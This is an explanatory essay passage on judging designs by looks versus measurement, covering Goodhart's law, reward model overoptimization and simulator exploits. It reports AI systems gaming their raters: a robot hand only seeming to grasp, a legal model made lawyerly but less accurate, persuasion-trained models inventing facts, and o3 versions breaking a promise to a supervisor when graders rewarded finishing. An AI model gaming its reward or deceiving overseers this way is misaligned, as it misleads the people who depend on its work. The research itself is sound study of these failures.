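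The number of prototypes may matter less than what a team learned from them. Team 5 had built only three physical prototypes but had finished a system for measuring energy. Teams 2 and 5 made the two lowest predictions, and both mentioned the motor's friction when making them. Team 1 had built 20 physical prototypes but was still comparing buckets for catching the water, and its prediction was higher. With five teams, the evidence is only suggestive, and more capable teams may also build more prototypes. Hope may also have raised the predictions, since the teams were judging their own unfinished designs.

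People with no stake in a design can also badly misjudge its cost and performance. In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong and Camburn (2026) gave 30 design and engineering professionals, with an average of 5.2 years of experience, pictures and descriptions of 12 designs, including a thumb-powered emergency light, a ventilator, a go-kart and a model rocket. The professionals predicted what each design would cost to build and how it would perform on one measure, such as brightness or top speed.

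Yong and Camburn asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model that newer models have far surpassed, the same questions 30 times. They also tested a version that could search more than 20,000 projects from Instructables, a website where people publish instructions for things they have built.

| Forecaster | Error in cost | Error in performance | Performance forecasts within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 194% | 385% | 0 of 12 designs |
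| Experts as a group | 85% | 211% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, single answers | 58% | 109% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, repeated answers | 45% | 86% | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-4o with Instructables, single answers | 20% | 33% | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-4o with Instructables, repeated answers | 12% | 22% | 11 of 12 |

A few wild guesses could account for much of the experts' large error. Some experts took the model rocket for a real space rocket, although they had its dimensions. For individuals, Yong and Camburn used the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which large errors dominate. If nine experts are each wrong by only 20%, but a tenth misreads the design and guesses 20 times the true value, an error of 1,900%, the root mean square error is 601%.

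For the group, Yong and Camburn instead used the average size of the errors, which is 208% in the same example. The error seems to fall by two thirds, although nobody has combined any guesses and the ten answers are the same. The table therefore can't show how much experts gain from pooling their forecasts.

The correct answers are also uncertain. Yong and Camburn took them from the projects' own descriptions and did not test the 12 designs. The benchmark for the ventilator is 750 millilitres per kilogram, or more than 50 litres for a 70 kg patient, which is several times what human lungs can hold. An expert who gave a medically sensible figure would have been marked almost completely wrong. For other designs, the right answer depends on the intended use. For example, a small emergency light may need only 30 to 50 lumens, while a camping light may need 300 to 500.

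GPT-4o had an advantage when it could search Instructables, because the 12 designs came from published projects and research papers, and it could have looked up the answer for any that were in the database. It may also have been trained on some of the projects, which would help it even without the database. Its lead over the experts is still large enough that a designer would be wise to ask a model for a second opinion on cost, which can be estimated well from similar projects.

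Yong and Camburn also carried out one physical test. The model with the database suggested adding thin vanes inside a hair-dryer nozzle and predicted 10 to 15% more airflow and 6 to 12% less noise. They built the nozzle and measured, on average, 10% more airflow and 3% less noise. The airflow forecast was about right and the noise forecast was too optimistic, but one nozzle is limited evidence of the model's accuracy. The experts predicted the usability of the 12 designs better than the model did, scoring 81 against 72 on a measure of how closely their words matched the issues in the project documents.

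### Why the results disagree

| Task | Judges | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 2, 8 or 16 drones (Xu and colleagues) | 156 students, 4 professionals | Ranking from simulated figures | Pictures 11%, 1% and 1% correct; data 97%, 48% and 41%; both 64%, 30% and 24% |
| Predict which of two robots wins (Evans and colleagues) | 49 students | Ranking by experts | More accurate after intuitive questions; accuracy not reported |
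| Rank products by function (Detchprohm and colleagues) | 91 students | Specifications and customer ratings | Slightly better than guessing; no steady effect of drawing quality |
| Forecast the efficiency of one's own generator (Ege and colleagues) | 5 teams | Physical test | Predicted 15 to 40%, measured 0 to 6.66% |
| Forecast performance from a concept (Yong and Camburn) | 30 professionals | Figures from project descriptions | Individual error 385%, group error 211% |

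The studies' results differ partly because they compare human judgement with different things. The two studies with the most favourable results compare it with other human opinions, from experts in one case and customers in the other. People share many ideas about what a good machine looks like, so they can agree with each other and still be wrong about the machine. In the generator contest, the only study that physically tested every finished machine, the predictions were far too high.

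Forecasting performance is also a different task from choosing between designs. Overestimating every design by the same amount makes the forecasts wrong without changing how the designs rank, so the errors of the generator teams and the 30 professionals are poor evidence about how well people choose.

Familiarity probably matters too. Students have seen coffee makers and scissors at work, and the MIT students had just built robots for the same contest. Few people have flown a drone with propellers at different heights. Trustworthy expert intuition likewise depends on practice with similar cases. A preference for conventional shapes works well when the best design is conventional, but the best design in the drone study was always unconventional.

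The most general explanation is that pictures leave out quantities that decide the result. A picture doesn't show how hard a stepper motor is to turn. A higher battery voltage lets an electric motor spin faster but hardly changes how a drone looks. In the set of two drones, the better one runs on a 22.2-volt battery and the other on an 11.1-volt battery. In the set of eight, the best drone is one of only two with the higher voltage.

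Giving people the missing numbers only partly helps, since a third of those who had correctly chosen the odd-looking drone from its data changed their minds when they saw it. Some may have suspected a real weakness, such as instability in a crosswind, which a designer could test for before rejecting the drone.

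## What happens when designs are selected by how they look

Even if people could judge machines fairly well by eye, selecting designs this way could work poorly, and designing machines to look right could work even worse. How much performance a designer loses depends mainly on how strict the selection is and on whether someone can change a machine's looks without changing how it works.

### Picking the best-looking design

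Suppose we put judged and measured performance on scales where the average design scores 0 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 1. Suppose also that the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that they follow the familiar bell curve together, with correlation r. We can then split performance into a part that a viewer can see and a part that a viewer can't:

performance = r × looks + √(1 − r²) × hidden part.

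The hidden part also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is unrelated to looks. If we draw two designs at random, the chance that the better-looking one performs better is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The chance of correctly picking the better of two designs depends on the correlation r between judged and measured performance. It is 0.5 at r = 0, 0.67 at r = 0.5 and 0.80 at r = 0.8. The engineering students who ranked household products by function got about 60% of pairs right, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3.

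The best-looking of n designs has an expected performance of r times the expected maximum of n standard normal values, because the hidden part of performance averages zero however good a design looks. The table gives this expected performance for r = 0.5, in standard deviations above the average design. The last column gives the number of randomly drawn designs someone would have to test to do at least as well as judging all n by eye.

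| Designs to choose from | Best-looking | Best in a test of all | Random tests needed to match the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 12 |

If catapults throw 18 m on average with a standard deviation of 10 m, the best-looking of 100 should throw about 30 m and the best performer about 43 m. Choosing by eye gives about half the improvement that testing gives. That is still much better than choosing at random, and the loss may be acceptable when tests take a lot of effort. But inspecting 100 designs does no better than testing six, so choosing by eye saves effort only if a test takes more than about 17 times as much effort as an inspection.

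Selecting designs by looks also makes looks a weaker guide to performance among those that remain. The correlation between the two falls from 0.5 among all designs to about 0.23 among the best-looking tenth, because those designs all look good and their performance differs mainly for reasons that can't be seen. A designer who has narrowed the options by looks should therefore rely less on looks for the final choice.

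### Designing for looks

So far the designs existed before anyone judged them. Now suppose a designer has ten units of effort to divide between function and appearance. A unit spent on function, such as placing the release hook correctly, adds 1 to performance and 1 to looks. A unit spent on appearance, such as fitting decorative braces, adds 2 to looks and nothing to performance.

A designer who wants performance spends all ten units of effort on function and gets a performance of 10 and a looks score of 10. Spending all ten on appearance instead raises the looks score to 20 and cuts performance to 0, so a designer who wants looks does that. That designer would make the same choice even if a unit of appearance added only 1.1 to looks, because a unit of function adds 1.

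Past designs may not reveal this problem. Suppose earlier designers always spent two units on appearance and between two and eight on function. Each design's looks score was then 4 more than its performance, so the two were perfectly correlated. Yet a designer who starts maximising looks will produce a machine that doesn't work. Whether looks are a safe target depends on which kind of spending raises the looks score most per unit, and a correlation among old designs doesn't reveal that. If viewers could recognise decorative braces and gave no credit for them, spending on function would raise the score most, and looks would be a safe target.

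Effort usually brings diminishing returns, which makes the outcome less extreme. Suppose f units of effort on function add √f to both performance and looks, while a units on appearance add 2√a to looks alone. A designer who has ten units and maximises looks spends two on function and eight on appearance. Performance is then 1.41, or 45% of the 3.16 that ten units on function would have given.

### Goodhart's law

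Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because choosing the highest score also selects for error. The catapult with the highest mark among 100 probably deserves a good mark, but its mark is probably also inflated by a flaw nobody can see. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right. With r = 0.5, a designer can halve a mark of 2.5 and correctly expect a performance of 1.25, but halving every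 mark leaves the choice unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if some marks are more reliable than others. A strange machine with a mark of 2 and an r of 0.3 has an expected performance of 0.6, so a conventional one with a mark of 1.5 and an r of 0.6 is the better choice, at 0.9.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes designs into a range where the old relationship between looks and performance no longer holds. Among flimsy trebuchets, those with thicker beams look sturdier and work better because they don't break. Once the beam is strong enough, extra thickness still makes it look sturdier, but the added mass absorbs energy that would otherwise go to the stone. The change can also be sudden, since lengthening the arm might improve the throw only until the arm hits the ground.

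*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Careful builders may produce both neat joints and accurate machines, so neat joints are a good sign. But if a workshop tells careless builders to sand and varnish their joints, their machines won't throw any better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with a different aim. A seller who knows that buyers judge pumps by their casings can fit a heavy casing around a weak pump. An owner can also create the problem by paying a workshop for every brace it adds to a frame, because good frames have tended to have many braces. The workshop will then add useless ones.

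### When a few large errors decide the choice

In the normal model, stricter selection always improves expected performance, though by less than it raises the scores. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the sum of true value and an error, and examines how true value changes as the minimum acceptable score rises.

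The effect of stricter selection depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then as selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the accepted designs returns to the average of all designs, the same as choosing at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected value grows without limit as selection becomes stricter, provided that true value has no upper limit.

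The table compares two invented judges whose marks both have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. One judge's errors are normally distributed. The other's follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so large errors become about eight times rarer each time their size doubles. Each entry is the average performance of the designs that pass, in standard deviations above the average design.

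| Lowest mark accepted | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The heavy-tailed judge is slightly better when selection is mild, because most of its errors are small. At higher thresholds, a design is more likely to pass because the judge has completely misread it than because it is excellent. The correlation is the same for both judges, so a designer can't use it to tell which situation applies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result for errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's. In that case, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome.

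Nobody seems to have measured the tail of people's errors about machines. A ten-point scale limits the size of each error, but most of the designs marked 10 could still be misjudged. Kwa and colleagues examined two programs that score text and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. However, their reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

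### The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs directly on how their behaviour looked to people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A second program, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of A and B, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

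e^A / (e^A + e^B).

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted score, while people kept comparing new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

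A single camera made hovering in front of the ball look like grasping it, and training rewarded the robot for what people preferred to see. As in the effort example, hovering was the easier way to look successful. Nothing suggests that the robot intended to mislead anyone. The case proves that training can produce this behavior, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often it does.

Human feedback also worked well in some of the same experiments. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. On a task with a four-legged robot, human feedback did better than the same number of comparisons made automatically from the true score, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. An upright robot can walk, so this visible cue led the program towards the goal.

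It was important to keep collecting feedback during training. In a separate test, the researchers generated the comparisons automatically from the true score instead of asking people. When all of these comparisons came from the start of training, the results could be bizarre. In the video game Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. Because the reward model had learned from early, clumsy play, it was a poor guide to the behaviour that training later produced.

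### How performance rises and then falls

The robot hand is a single case, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance changes as a program is optimised harder for a rater's scores. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, then had language models produce text that the smaller models scored highly. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

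When the program simply picks the best of n answers, the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones. Its square is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before it did harm.

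Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better within the usual range, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. They point out that regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the fall, since the true score would then always rise with the proxy. Their experiment leaves out errors by the raters themselves, who can prefer something that only appears to be what they want, and they give the robot hand as an example.

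The pattern also appears in more recent systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker AI judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that was not used in training also scored the answers. For the main medical model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The drop was larger in science, where the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

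The stronger judge is also a model and can be wrong. A constant bias would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the other curve rises. Yang and colleagues tried removing about half of the criteria at random at each step, so that the program couldn't rely on any single one. In science, this raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

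### More successes and more convincing failures

A robot that opens the wrong drawer is a closer modern counterpart to the hand. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a set. They rewarded it using Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed the instruction. The table shows the percentage-point change in each outcome's share, compared with rewarding the robot when the simulator registered the task as complete.

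| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Opened another drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect carried over to a physical arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials before this training, in 24.2% after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training on task completion.

Two common checks would have missed the problem, because success rose during training and Robometer was generally good at recognising failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. This fell to 54%, close to guessing, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise.

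Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that also penalises the program for moving far from its original behaviour. In the best solution, each attempt's new frequency is proportional to

old frequency × e^(score / β),

where a larger β means gentler training. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above that of the attempts it can replace. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes should become more common at the expense of the rest. As a rough check, we can give every attempt its group's average score and set β to 0.5. Successes then go from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. The measured figures after training were 27% and 25%.

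The rule also worked on a different task, stacking a red cube when another cube was nearby. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, the error rose from 20% of attempts to 69%, while in the other two it disappeared. The prediction needs only one set of labelled attempts from before training, so a designer could use it to reject a rater early.

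Their repair resembles the white lines that helped people judge the robot hand. After each attempt in simulation, they return every object not named in the instruction to its original place, render the images again and score those images with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this change, wrong-drawer attempts barely increased, and success rose about as much as when the reward was task completion.

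In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model judged from images whether a robot had succeeded at assembling a nut. The model's predicted reward kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Raters of text also reward wrong answers that look right. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with a proxy reward for correct reasoning. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four.

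In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and misleading language also became more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. The models became much more persuasive and also invented more facts, especially when the listener was stubborn.

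These experiments differ too much in their tasks and measures to give a general rate of failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating such results as evidence of shared mechanisms rather than of a universal law. None of the experiments trained a program to design machines that people rate by eye, so applying their results to that case is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because both people and image-reading models often judge a robot or a machine from pictures that leave out something decisive.

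### Programs that take the rater into account

In the robot examples, training could favour a misleading result even if the program had no representation of the rater. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on what they believe a grader wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

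The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which graders reward a particular style of code and the developer wants the opposite style. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. A model guided only by what the developer wants would use the developer's preferred style in both cases. The versions often used the style that graders reward instead, and later versions generally did so more.

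In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that graders reward finishing the task | Told that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
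| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that measured only honesty could have made it look like an improvement. Højmark and colleagues warn that with an imperfect grader, such a model can pursue what looks correct over what is correct. This comes close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to produce.

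The finding concerns unfinished versions of one model, and the researchers deliberately put the grader and the developer in conflict. It doesn't show that a finished model would design machines to fool people. But a program that has learned what its raters look for can search directly for designs that satisfy them. A correlation between looks and performance, measured on designs by people who weren't trying to impress a rater, would then be little help in predicting how well the program's designs work.

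### When mild selection helps

One reply is that designers don't have to optimise so hard. In the normal model, the better-looking design has the higher expected performance whenever looks and performance are positively correlated. Mild selection helped even with heavy-tailed errors. Gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before they fell, as did the stronger judge's scores in Yang and colleagues' experiments. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical results avoid extremal Goodhart, and that problems start when people optimise too hard.

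This is a good argument for choosing among existing designs, as long as looks predict performance among them. In the drone study, looks predicted almost nothing, so there was little benefit. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks six robot-control models partly by asking crowdworkers which of two videos shows the better performance. The ranking may be useful while developers are trying to make robots work, but it would become less trustworthy if they began training their robots to win these votes.

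The argument is weaker when the judgement shapes the designs. In the effort example, performance falls as soon as a designer moves the first unit of effort from function to appearance, so there is no safe early stage. The legal model seems to have had no safe early stage either. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while its answers became more lawyerly in appearance. Its reward was almost uncorrelated with accuracy during training, so gentler training would have helped little.

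Whether mild selection helps also depends on how much harm the convincing failures do. Robometer's training raised successes by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. If a wrong drawer does no more harm than any other failure, the robot has improved. If it does as much harm as a success does good, perhaps because the drawer contains something fragile, the training has no net benefit. Gentler training wouldn't change this balance much, because wrong-drawer failures increased from the beginning.

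Judging designs by eye is most useful for choosing which ones to test. If looks and performance correlate at r = 0.5 with normal errors, a designer who tests the ten best-looking of 100 designs and keeps the best performer can expect it to be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Testing ten at random gives 1.5 and testing all 100 gives 2.5, so choosing the ten by eye gives most of the benefit of testing the other 90. The designer should still test a few designs that look wrong, in case the correlation is lower than expected or even negative.

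If a program optimises for looks, someone has to measure performance along the way to know when to stop. Yang and colleagues could tell when the answers were best because they used the stronger judge every 20 steps, though it cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one. The cheap judge's scores alone did not show that the answers had started to get worse.

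## When the measured score is the misleading one

Measuring performance during a search protects a designer only if the measurement is sound. A simulator's score is also a proxy for real performance, and a program that keeps the highest scorers will keep designs that score well because of the simulator's mistakes. An onlooker who says that a top-scoring machine can't possibly work may therefore be right.

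A score can mislead because the simulator gets the physics wrong, because the simulator leaves out a limit that real machines have, or because the score covers only part of the intended purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a text on AI that acts in the physical world, groups the first two as one kind of gap between simulation and reality, alongside inaccurate sensor readings and situations that training never covered. Each gap needs a different remedy, so engineers have to identify the cause before they change anything.

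### Errors in the simulated physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve designs on computers. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, made of blocks, to swim. Some twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for slow movements but creates energy in fast ones.

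A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy for ever. In the simplest form of Euler's method, every step multiplies that energy by

1 + (2πfΔt)²,

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of a step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 51 times its original energy after one second. A search for fast swimmers in such a simulator will therefore tend to find twitching ones.

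A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and sank slightly into the ground between time steps. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing them upward, and the push carried them along.

In 1997, Feldt evolved a program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect results almost immediately. The braking force was so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt became suspicious because such a hard problem had been solved so quickly, a warning sign that people can notice without seeing the machine.

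### Limits that the simulator leaves out

Another program in Lehman and colleagues' collection designed a lens system that scored twice as well as designs researchers had thought were probably the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 m thick. The design met the formal specification because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

*Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with continuum robots designed by OpenAI's GPT-5. These robots bend along their length like a tentacle when motors pull on tendons. GPT-5 produced 15 designs for each of 14 tasks, such as catching an object or crawling through a tunnel. Of these designs, 96.2% were valid, meaning they ran without failing and had a plausible structure, but only 26.7% managed their task after a learning program had trained them to move.

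Some designs that did well in simulation were impossible to build as specified. A simulated tendon can run straight between attachment points, through any body parts in the way, but a real cable has to go around them. The route also changes how hard the tendon must pull, because its turning effect on a joint is its tension multiplied by its distance from the joint. If a simulated tendon cuts across a bent finger 4 cm from the joint, and a real cable has to follow the finger 1 cm from the joint, the real cable needs four times the tension.

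The simulated motors had a similar advantage. A real gearbox increases force by reducing speed, so a robot that needs both must carry a bigger, heavier motor, which also gives off more heat. In the simulation, a design could have a very high gear ratio without any of these drawbacks. Chen and colleagues say this gave some robots more power for their size than almost any real motor could supply.

Three of the best designs were also built with a 3D printer, and all three did their task. This is good evidence that the simulator got the bending and gripping roughly right. It is not much evidence about the motors, because all three robots had a large base with plenty of room for them.

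An experienced builder could have caught both faults by looking at a drawing, which would show that a tendon passed through a solid part and that there was no space for a motor. The builder's judgment is useful here because it draws on knowledge that nobody put into the simulator.

### Scores that leave out part of the purpose

When Sims evolved creatures to walk, their score was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing useful legs, and some somersaulted to travel farther. If a 10 m column topples around its foot, its centre moves 5 m to the side, which averages 0.5 m per second without a step. A real column would do the same, so the physics was fine. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

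Such repairs can open new loopholes. Krcah wanted creatures that jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some achieved this height by being motionless towers. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now grew a heavy head on a long thin pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before. The Besiege rules against carrying or rolling the boulder prevent similar shortcuts.

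The score can also omit something much less obvious than a falling tower. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that inserts a part into a fixture. The simulator counts a success when the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not stay there in a real fixture.

A badly chosen score can also mark good work as a failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that AI systems write for robots, cites an analysis of failed attempts in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the robot's instructions or contradicted them. Some of those robots may have been marked as failing even though they did exactly what they were told.

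### A circuit tested on one chip

Tests on real hardware avoid simulator errors, but they can be too narrow. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved directly on a chip whose connections a computer could rewrite. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, which many people thought was impossible. Each candidate ran on the chip for five seconds. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

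The result would have alarmed most circuit designers. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connected path to the output. Holding those few at a fixed value still made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit as exploiting the manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson's evidence is more modest, since it comes from moving the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. A different circuit from the final generation was almost perfect in the new position, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked perfectly only within the temperature range in which it had evolved, which spanned about 10°C.

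A designer who distrusted this circuit would have been right not to manufacture it, even though it did work on that part of that chip in that laboratory. A commercial product has to work on thousands of chips and in cold and hot rooms, which the score did not measure.

### When appearance and physical checks disagree

In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) scored each simulation on how it looks and on whether it obeys physics. They gave AI agents 168 tasks based on 61 computer graphics papers. In each task, the agent receives a scene, such as a cloth above an obstacle, and writes a program that calculates how everything moves.

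For the appearance score, GPT-5.6 Sol looks at 20 frames of the resulting video and judges whether the expected events happen. The physical score comes from formulas applied to the recorded positions, speeds and forces. These formulas check, for example, whether mass stays constant and whether solid objects pass through each other. The final mark is the average of the two scores, or zero if the program doesn't run. The best agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged 48.7 and 46.7 out of 100.

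In one task, a square cloth falls onto a sharp edge and a point. The versions by Claude Opus 5 and Qwen-3.8-Max scored similarly for appearance, because in both videos the cloth falls, lands on the obstacles and settles in folds. But in Qwen's version, many of the small elements that make up the cloth had turned inside out, and the cloth had sunk into the obstacles. This was hard to see in the frames, and only the physical checks revealed it.

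GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 for appearance and 73.7 for physics. It passed the checks for overlapping balls and balanced contact forces, and nearly passed a third, which compared the balls' positions with their speeds. It scored zero on the fourth because the change in the balls' total momentum did not match the outside forces that the program had recorded. This check relies on the program's own records, so the failure could come from errors in the records rather than in the motion.

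The physical score was misleading for an arch of loose blocks that friction should hold up. Kimi-K2.7-Code's arch stood and GLM-5.3's collapsed. The appearance score separated the two clearly, but their physical scores were nearly the same. None of the checks tested whether the arch was still standing, and falling blocks can obey the laws of mechanics as well as stationary ones do.

In another task, moving air should have spun up a wind turbine, but in GPT-5.6 Sol's version the rotor barely moved. The simulation still got a perfect physical score. One check compares the change in the rotor's spin with the turning force on it, and the two agree when both are close to zero.

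These examples support using both kinds of evidence, but Jiang and colleagues picked them to make that point, so we can't tell from them how often the two scores conflict. The arch is also a weaker argument for judging by eye than it seems, because a program could easily check whether the top block is still in place. Judging by eye is most useful when nobody has thought of the right check in advance.

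The appearance score is based on an AI model's answers to specific questions about each scene, not on a general impression of quality. On 231 videos, the model's scores correlated at 0.73 with those of human experts. On the 40 videos that more than one expert rated, the correlation between experts was 0.62, so the experts disagreed with each other quite a lot.

### How well simulators can predict

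Simulators often predict real performance well. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of teaching a robot arm on four tasks: putting a mug on a plate, stacking bowls, fitting a ring onto a peg and putting toys in a box. They trained and tested each method both on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the scene. Across the 16 combinations of method and task, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.971 when the methods learned only from robot demonstrations, and 0.894 when they also learned from videos of people. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.91, for four control programs on three tasks.

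Part of the agreement in H2RBench comes from differences between tasks. Putting a mug on a plate is easier than fitting a ring onto a peg, both in simulation and in reality. This alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the simulator's scores didn't separate good methods from bad ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also points out that a correlation doesn't directly measure whether a simulator ranks competitors correctly.

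Xiao and colleagues measured ranking errors within each task. For each method, they identified the methods that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it and took the largest gap in real success rate. These gaps averaged 1.4 percentage points with robot demonstrations alone and 6.0 with human videos added. Stacking bowls was the worst task, at 17.1 points with human videos, probably because it depends on precise contact. Someone choosing a method by its simulated score would usually have given up little real success rate.

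This result does not extend easily to designs that a program has selected for their simulated scores. Xiao and colleagues compared established methods on one fixed robot arm, and nobody had searched thousands of robots for the one with the highest simulated score.

An earlier study of robot navigation did include programs that had trained for a long time in the simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation programs on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulated copy made from a scan of the laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Some programs had learned to cut corners by sliding, an example of Goodhart's law in which the programs exploited a simulator rather than a human rater.

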